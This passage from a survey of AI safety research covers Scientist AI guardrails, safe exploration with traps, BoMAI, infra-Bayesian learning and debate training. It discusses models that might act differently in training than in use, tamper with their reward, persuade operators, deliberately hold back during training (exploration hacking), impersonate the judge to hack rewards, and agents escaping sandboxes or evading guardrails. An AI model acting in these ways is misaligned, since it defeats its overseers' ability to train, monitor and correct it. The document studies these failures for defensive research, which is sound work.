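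In his talk, Bengio said that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withholding can be enough to make a guardrail fail, because if the network has registered signs of a faulty relay but doesn't use them in its answer, the action goes ahead. The paper's defence is that such isolated failures don't add up to a harmful plan, so the theorem doesn't need to rule them out.

### Misuse, mistakes and agents

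The theorem covers only harm that arises from the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that use the Predictor as a component. LawZero describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The guardrail may stop some misuse, as in the toxin example, but someone who controls the system can remove it.

Turning a predictor into an agent takes little work. As one reader of the 2025 proposal pointed out, a model that only rates chess moves becomes a player once its ratings are used to choose moves. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that no theorem about training can establish that nobody will add code that uses a predictor's outputs to choose actions. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit. They want any agency to come from code that people can inspect, and they leave the safety of the resulting agents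 to later work.

LawZero itself intends to build such an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one network would both choose actions and estimate their harm, and that training would stop it from optimising its actions where its harm estimates are unreliable. He believes similar mathematics will apply, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover this design.

LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for agents that other companies train. In the same interview, Bengio called a completely adversarial case "hopeless" because there will always be some way past an imperfect guardrail. A capable agent trying to evade the Predictor would come close to that case. Bengio expects the guardrail to reduce the risk and allow time to develop the agentic version.

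Other critics doubt that the design would be useful. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a post about the 2025 proposal, argues that nobody can learn what causes what from observations without causal assumptions or experiments, so a system that never acts would fall behind agents that explore. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The 2026 paper answers that people or the scaffold can gather information, and the Predictor can learn from the results. This avoids the objection in principle, but it is unclear whether the arrangement can keep up with agents that choose their own experiments.

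The post also warns that a question about curing cancer might produce a plan to build a dangerous agent, and that a Predictor trained on human text would imitate the malicious characters in it. The guardrail is meant to withhold the plan, and treating text as communication acts is meant to prevent the imitation. Both safeguards depend on the Predictor working as intended.

### What experiments have tested

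In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether ordinary language models already have one quality that Scientist AI training is supposed to produce. The Predictor can estimate a probability directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two results should agree. For example, if a source is careful with probability 70%, and its claim is true with probability 90% if it is careful and 50% if it is careless, the claim's probability should be

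$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78.$$

Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as a source's past reports or an inspection log, and asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation so that the models couldn't see their other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the one calculated from its parts. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions.

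Depending on the model, direct answers with a large gap were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as those with a small gap. This gives some support to penalising inconsistency in training, but consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08 in log-odds, while its average distance from the truth was 0.34.

The inconsistencies mostly varied from question to question, with only a small lean in one direction. This pattern is quite different from the coordinated errors that worry Bengio and colleagues, but the questions weren't about harm and none of the models had Scientist AI training. The experiment doesn't measure $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$.

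LawZero's own published experiment addresses a different question, whether models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. Its researchers switched off some activations or added random noise to them in Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. According to LawZero, all the models could easily identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch activations off during training, a technique called dropout, so a model might be able to recognise when it is in training. That would be a serious problem for the Predictor, because it could then make its harmful errors only in use, where they wouldn't raise its loss.

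LawZero's list of research in November 2026 included no test of a trained Predictor. The paper proposes several, such as checking whether the Predictor gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" on subjects where it has seen mostly opinions. It also suggests retraining an existing language model with the new objective to see whether honesty improves. Because the full design calls for training from scratch, success with a retrained model would be only indirect evidence for the theorem.

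Canada and Germany are providing LawZero with 300 million Canadian dollars for this work, including money for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Bengio expects the early systems to be rough, but agreed with his 80,000 Hours interviewer that they would still improve on current guardrails. He also said the mathematics probably won't apply to them, because they won't meet all of its conditions.

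## Can agents that learn by trial and error be guaranteed to stay safe?

LawZero's Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to collect its own data and may do damage it can't undo. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example of such a *trap*. An agent has two actions, left and right. One earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. The agent doesn't know which is which and tries left first with probability $q$. Over $T$ steps, its expected loss compared with the best policy (its *regret*) is at least about $qT$ if left is the trap and $(1-q)T$ if right is. One of these is at least $T/2$, so no algorithm can keep regret low in both cases.

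Theorists usually prove low regret by assuming there are no traps. Some assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Others divide time into episodes and reset the environment after each one. Developers make the same assumption when they test agents in an isolated environment, and it failed in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents got out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works, which makes sense only if catastrophe is impossible. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret across a wide enough range of resettable environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

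### Why aiming for the optimum can be fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even a much weaker aim than low regret is dangerous. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best that is still available from wherever it has ended up. Formally, for every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

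$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right] = 0.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of the agent's policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best policy. An agent in a trap meets this standard because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. Then, with probability 1, any event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause $E$ with some fixed probability, however small. If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause it "incapacitated", since a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. The theorem also applies if $E$ is a permanent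 blackout.

To see why, suppose the agent has endless opportunities to try some course of action but tries it only twice. A second environment could be identical except that a third try brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the third try in the second environment either and permanently misses the best available reward, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore keep trying every computable course of action, including any that causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The chance that $E$ has not happened after $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

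One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he couldn't settle the question without jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test possibilities like this one, even when the test could destroy it.

A Bayesian agent that simply maximises expected reward may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worth it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most

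$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.46,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent gives up, and so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Whether it gives up before it reaches a trap depends on its prior.

### One switch and three agents

Suppose a controller runs a generator at a setting that earns 0.5 a day. It can keep that setting or flip a switch that nobody has used, which has a 95% chance of raising earnings to 1 a day and a 5% chance of permanently wrecking the generator.

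An exploring agent throws the switch on the first day. So does an agent that maximises expected reward over a long period, because 0.95 is more than 0.5. If 100 generators each had such a switch, about five would be lost.

A pessimistic agent collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the action with the best worst case among them. At $\beta = 0.9$ it keeps only the hypothesis that the switch is safe, so it throws the switch. At $\beta = 0.97$ it keeps both hypotheses. The worst case is then 0 if it throws the switch and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone.

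The remaining agent can let an adviser choose. Suppose the adviser never throws a dangerous switch, and throws a safe one on 20% of the days when the agent asks. A single throw by the adviser therefore proves that the switch is safe. If the adviser hasn't thrown it after 34 days of asking, the probability that it is safe is below 1%, and the agent stops asking. The table shows what each agent earns on average over 1,000 days.

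| Agent | Switch is safe | Switch is a trap | Average at 95% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| Pessimistic, $\beta = 0.97$, no help | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Asks an adviser | 998 | 500 | 973 |

The agent with an adviser does best because it gets information about the switch that it could not safely collect itself. This works only if the adviser is right about which switches are dangerous.

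### A regret bound with an adviser

Kosoy proved a theorem based on this idea. The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and the adviser's behavior in it. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a best action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

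The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action. If so, it lets the adviser choose instead. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, since otherwise it might keep delegating because of very unlikely hypotheses.

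The proof tracks the agent's uncertainty, which starts at $\ln N$. Each delegation reduces it on average by an amount at least proportional to $\eta\epsilon$, so the expected number of delegations is at most about $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. Raising $\eta$ reduces the number of delegations but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis and enter a trap. The probability of discarding it is at most $\eta(N-1)$.

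Let $H$ be the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps it cares about. With a suitable $\eta$ and a long enough horizon, Kosoy's bound is

$$\text{average loss per step} \;\le\; C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N\,(1/\epsilon + A)(\bar t + 1)}{H}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound on the loss shrinks as $H$ grows, while the number of delegations grows only like $H^{1/4}$. A horizon 10,000 times longer needs about ten times as many.

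This bound holds in finite time, but it is loose. The loss per step can't exceed 1, so with 100 hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\bar t = 0$ and $C = 1$, the bound is informative only when $H$ exceeds about 55 trillion steps. At one step a second, that is 1.7 million years. The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The requirement that the adviser never enters a trap is also demanding. Kosoy regards the conditions on the adviser as relatively mild, and they may be for operating a familiar machine, but they are harder to accept where experts sometimes make fatal mistakes. Regret also counts only lost reward, so a disaster that leaves the reward unchanged does not count as a trap.

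### A pessimist that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) dropped the restriction to finitely many states. Its agent can consider any countable set of world models that includes the true one. The agent chooses pessimistically, like the agent at the switch, but it can also defer to a mentor. To decide when to defer, it draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's best worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst case is 0.

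The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true environment in which the reward drops to 0 for ever once $E$ occurs, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be its prior probability. Then

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. The inequality behind the guardrail bound for arbitrary data shows that the true model's posterior seldom falls far below its prior, so the same holds for $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always keeps $\mu_E$. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but their set of models must include $\mu_E$. The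 set of all models that run within certain time and memory limits does so if $E$ can be recognised within slightly tighter limits.

This bound holds from the first step, but the performance guarantees are asymptotic. The agent's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time bound on performance in environments this general.

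The guarantee requires extreme caution. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million and the developer wants 99% confidence, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999999. A long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action could raise the probability of the true model, but it wouldn't raise the probability of $\mu_E$ relative to the true model.

The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this cautious would probably leave the first use of a new medical treatment to its mentor. Once an event has happened, such as a small chemical spill caused by the mentor, the theorem no longer protects against it happening again. The agent can still outperform its mentor at familiar tasks. If heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

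### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

A capable agent might also do irreversible harm on purpose, by seizing control of its own reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that should eventually have no reason to do this. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. The episode ends before the operator can open the door, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world after the episode ends.

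The agent also has to believe this. If it suspects that its reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed, it might persuade the operator to have someone change the number in memory after the operator leaves. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all the data equally well.

Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on the prior. They multiply a model's prior probability by $\beta^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory it uses to predict events within an episode. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the pessimist's.) A model in which rewards depend on events outside the room should need extra memory to track those events. If it needs 20 more memory cells and $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty cuts its prior probability by an extra factor of about a million.

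According to the theorem, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a *benign* model, meaning one whose rewards don't depend on outside effects of the agent's actions in that episode. BoMAI plans with the model it considers most probable. That model eventually predicts accurately and, if $\beta$ is small enough, very probably uses no more memory than the true model. By assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model, so a model with both properties must be benign.

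A human mentor explores for BoMAI during some episodes, which become less and less frequent, and BoMAI's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. But the theorem sets no limit on how many episodes pass before the agent becomes unambitious. Until then, it may plan with a model in which power over the outside world is useful.

The memory assumption is plausible but unproved. The paper's evidence is that successful programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents used more memory in larger environments, which is only loosely related to the assumption. BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. The paper considers this a failure that people can fix by tinkering. That seems too optimistic if the operator acts on a wrong answer outside the room, since an agent can cause harm there without any incentive to.

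### When no hypothesis is exactly true

All these constructive results assume realizability. Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda, which treats alignment as a problem about what agents can learn about the world and one another, aims to weaken that assumption. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why realizability is especially doubtful when several agents learn at once. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may not belong to the set itself. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's hypotheses do not include his actual strategy.

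*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed. For each action, an ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions. The true distribution may be a different member of the set each time, and may depend on what the agent did earlier. The earlier guardrail allowed only failure rates of 1% and 10%, so it had no true hypothesis when the rate was 3%. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis "between 1% and 5%" would be true, and would remain true if the rate drifted within that range.

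Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret against a true hypothesis $M$ as the agent's greatest possible shortfall from

$$T \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r],$$

which is the best reward that someone who knew $M$ could be sure of over $T$ rounds. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which can only partly predict what other drivers will do. Suppose a motorway trip is worth between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on those drivers, and a side road between 0.5 and 0.6. The standard is then 0.5 per trip. A car that always takes the side road has no regret, even if the motorway would have been worth 0.9 every day. If the hypotheses also include a more precise true one, that the motorway is worth at least 0.8, a car with low regret must average nearly 0.8.

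The realizability assumption is therefore weaker, but some hypothesis must still contain the truth. A very broad hypothesis may guarantee very little.

Appel and Kosoy proved that regret can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, in two settings. One is a class of linear bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action with no lasting effects and unknown linear equations partly determine the average outcome. The other is learning over repeated episodes with finitely many states. Their algorithms were not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner with the same growth in regret for a special case of the linear problem. They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, and describe the result as a small step.

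A simpler version of their algorithm, with regret of about $T^{2/3}$, shows how such a learner works. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, which starts out too small. It repeats one action for a block of rounds, averages the results, and enlarges the region if the average falls outside. It first tries any action for which the region contains no possible outcome, then chooses the action with the best worst case within the region. This works well when mistakes have no lasting effects, but in the generator example the algorithm could throw the switch because nothing is known about it.

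These theorems weaken the realizability assumption in environments without traps, while the results about advisers and mentors handle traps by assuming realizability. UK AISI lists finding an algorithm that handles traps without assuming full realizability as an open problem, and suggests password-guessing games as a test.

### Can anyone build these agents?

BoMAI and the pessimistic agent are mathematical ideals. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many rival worlds to make sure that the truth is among its hypotheses, and its designers call it "not remotely tractable". The pessimistic agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep its good properties, but an approximation could easily lose the property on which the proof depends. If a neural network generated the world models and left out $\mu_E$, the agent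 would have no reason to avoid $E$.

In a small experiment, Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and each of three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid traps when it acts on its own beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a similar success for infra-Bayesian agents, also in a small test environment.

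The negative theorem doesn't apply directly to today's systems either, because none of them is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. But it can still help researchers decide what to prove. If someone proved that a new training method led to optimal behaviour in all such environments, the theorem would imply that the agent would eventually cause every disaster that remained within its reach, unless the world offered near-perfect reward for ever.

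## Does training by debate lead to honest answers in the limit?

An adviser can keep an agent out of a trap only if the adviser recognises it. People may not recognise the traps facing a system that knows far more than they do, or be able to tell whether its answers are true. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training such systems by *debate*. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge favours. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, a system trained for long enough should learn to give true answers.

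Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces through the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now has to check only which version the company runs and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

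### What could unlimited debaters prove?

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a setting of 1,000 switches that meets a long list of conditions may take for ever, but anyone can check a setting that works. A debate goes further, because an opponent can reply. Let $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ be the arguments for "yes", $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ the replies, and $V$ the judge's verdict on question $x$. The "yes" side can always win if

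$$\exists a_1\,\forall b_1\,\exists a_2\,\forall b_2 \cdots\; V(x, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots) = \text{yes}.$$

In words, some opening argument has a good follow-up to every reply, and so on to the end of the debate. With ten possible arguments at each of 20 turns, there are $10^{20}$ possible debates, but the judge sees only one. If both sides play perfectly, that debate has the same winner that a search of all $10^{20}$ would find.

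Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge who can make only quick checks could decide any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. (Here "quick" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows only polynomially with the length of the question.) *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most $\log s + 3$ bits of the debate. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

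These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any machine will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. They expect an AI system's advantage over people to come mainly from what it has learned about the world, so they think a theory of debate should explain how debaters learn.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

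Beth Barnes's experiments with physics questions revealed a more immediate problem for limited debaters, the *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters may know that such an argument contains a mistake, but neither can feasibly find it.

Suppose $x$ is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. A standard test quickly shows both her and her opponent, Bob, that she is wrong. Alice argues that $x$ has no factor in any of ten ranges, which together cover every number up to $\sqrt{x}$. One of the ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor $x$ to know which. He picks a range, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has guessed correctly every time and can expose the lie is one in a million, so the judge almost always sees only claims that nobody could refute.

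An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For the software change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### The prover and the estimator

In prover-estimator debate, the debates are still short, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks a claim into parts, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each part is to be true.

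1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and lists $q$ subclaims whose answers would settle the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A trusted random process draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities. The rules work out whether the claim would be true given those answers, and compare the result with Bob's earlier probability.
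5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the players return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides the claim, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

With $j$ rounds still to come, Alice's reward is

$$R_j = s^{-j}\, c_j\,(z_j - p_j),$$

and Bob's is $-R_j$. Here $p_j$ is Bob's probability for the current claim, and $z_j$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. $c_j$ is 1 if Alice called the probability too low, $-1$ if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The number $s$, explained below, makes later rounds count for more. If the debate starts with $d$ rounds to come after the first, Alice also gets a small reward of $s^{-(d+1)}$ when an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers.

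Under these rules, obfuscation doesn't help Alice. Bob knows that $x$ isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0 and she misses the starting reward. When she lists ten ranges, he says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick a range and say that 90% is too low, but if she can't find the factor either, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero.

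Bob can't gain by lying indefinitely either. Suppose he gives a true claim a probability of 20%. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply 90% for the claim, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains the difference. If they also imply 20%, he has given at least one true subclaim too low a probability, and Alice can pursue it until the human judge settles it.

### Why the argument has to be stable

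The size of the error Alice can find in a subclaim depends on how much the claim relies on each subclaim. Suppose the claim is that a drug works, and the subclaims are that each of ten trials found a benefit. All ten did, and six would be enough to establish the claim. To keep the claim at 20%, Bob has to put an 80% probability on at least five trials having failed, so he must give some trial a probability of 60% or lower of having found a benefit. His error on the claim was 0.8, and his error on that trial is at least 0.4.

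If the claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, as a mathematical proof needs all its steps, Bob can spread his doubt across them. He gives each subclaim a 92% chance of being right and says that at most one is wrong, which leaves a 20% chance that all ten are right. Alice can then attack an error of only 0.08 in any one subclaim, and another such round would reduce it to 0.008.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* to degree $s$ (they write $\rho$) if the conclusion changes with probability at most $s\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The drug claim has $s = 2$ and the ten-step proof has $s = 10$. Bob can shrink his error by at most a factor of $s$ per round, so the rewards grow by the same factor to compensate.

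Requiring stable arguments makes the method less useful, but not less safe. Alice may lose with a true but unstable argument, but a competent Bob still defeats false arguments, stable or not. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for a proof in Lean instead.

The first version of the paper used a faulty definition, based on the probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are coauthors of the July 2026 revision.

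### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least $s^{-(d+1)}$ on average, however powerful Bob is. And for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob keeps her average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{s^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is as small as the designers like, though a smaller $\eta$ may require a larger Bob. An Alice who is right only 90% of the time can therefore earn little more than 90% of what honesty would bring her. It follows that if Alice commits to the best strategy she can, knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can, she answers more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Stackelberg equilibrium.

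The conditions can be strict. Both players must come within $\varepsilon/s^{d+1}$ of the best possible reward, and the conditions on Alice's knowledge and on stability may each fail on at most that fraction of questions. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $d = 5$, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but the fraction is 1 in 6,400 for $s = 2$ and 1 in 100 million for $s = 10$.

Training also has to detect differences that small. If rewards vary by about 1 from debate to debate, measuring the average reward to within 1/6,400 takes around 41 million debates, and measuring it to within 1/100,000,000 takes around $10^{16}$.

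Bob's computing needs are another obstacle. The theorem limits his size to a constant times

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

logic gates, each of which may consult a copy of Alice, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. If $q$ stays fixed while questions get longer, this grows only in proportion to $n$. But with ten subclaims, $s = 2$ and the other numbers above, it is about $10^{19}n$. A much smaller Bob might do as well, but the theorem doesn't promise one. Nor does it show how to train him. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown.

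### The safety case

The theorem describes players who have already learned to play well. UK AISI would rely on experiments to show that training has produced such players (Pfau, 2025, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*).

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues applies this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer has to show that training reached an approximate equilibrium, that equilibrium play is mostly honest, that errors stay rare once the agent is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. "Honest" here means giving correct answers, a stricter standard than not lying.

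### Has training reached an equilibrium?

The sketch describes its theoretical evidence that training would reach an equilibrium as weak. Efficient algorithms can find equilibria in games small enough to write down as a table, but debate is too large to write down this way.

Lechner and colleagues show that debaters can fail to learn even when a winning strategy exists. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and must work it out from the verdicts. In some cases, opponents who each try to win never learn the right answers, though two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. So how the debaters gather information may matter, as well as what the rules reward.

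Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate. Their debaters had 1 to 8 billion weights and answered multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, while a stronger model replaced the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But the models were small, the debates shallow and the training runs short, so a lack of scale could also explain the failure. The experiment does show that correct incentives are not enough to make a weak model learn.

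A much larger experiment gives more encouraging evidence about a simpler kind of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is training on rewards from an AI judge.) The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique of at most 50 to 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share.

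To see whether the players were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%. There was no clear sign that the players were repeatedly cycling through strategies, each beating the other's last one. This suggests that training had settled, but perhaps not on the best strategies. When the researchers trained Bob separately with the correct answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

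### What if a model holds back?

*Exploration hacking*, or holding back during training, can work because training reinforces only what a model tries. If a model uses a certain argument once in a million debates, a training run of 100,000 debates has about a 90% chance of never rewarding it.

This is a particular danger in debate because the honest equilibrium depends on Bob looking for Alice's mistakes. If Bob never tries the arguments that would expose one kind of lie, Alice can keep telling it. Both players' rewards then level off, just as they would at an honest equilibrium. Playing earlier and later versions against each other wouldn't reveal the problem if they all avoided the same arguments.

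*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) deliberately trained models to behave like this and found that they could resist later training on some tasks while doing well on related ones. This shows that models can behave this way, but not that ordinary training causes them to.

Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for ruling this out, such as training a second model to predict whether more exploration would increase the debater's reward, and using many attempts by a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debater should get. They still think the problem is easier than detecting bad intentions, because a developer only has to show that the model isn't passing up much reward, but showing this helps only if the reward favours honesty.

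### Is equilibrium play honest?

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and submits each line of debate to a judge. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The theorem about prover-estimator debate is meant to support the first claim.

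The second part could fail even with careful judges. Suppose one subclaim is that a program is "safe" because it passed its tests, and another is that "safe" programs can't leak data. A judge who sees only one subclaim may read "safe" in whatever sense makes that subclaim true, so both may be accepted even though they don't show that the program can't leak data. Some versions of debate let Bob question Alice about her use of terms across subclaims, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Some true answers may also be hard to defend. For example, an experienced researcher may know that an experiment is a bad idea without being able to give a step-by-step argument.

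The mathematics experiment tested the narrower question of whether an opponent, Bob, stops a model, Alice, from learning to fool the judge. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The difference at the peak is small, but it matters more that her accuracy with Bob didn't collapse afterwards, because a developer who lacks correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

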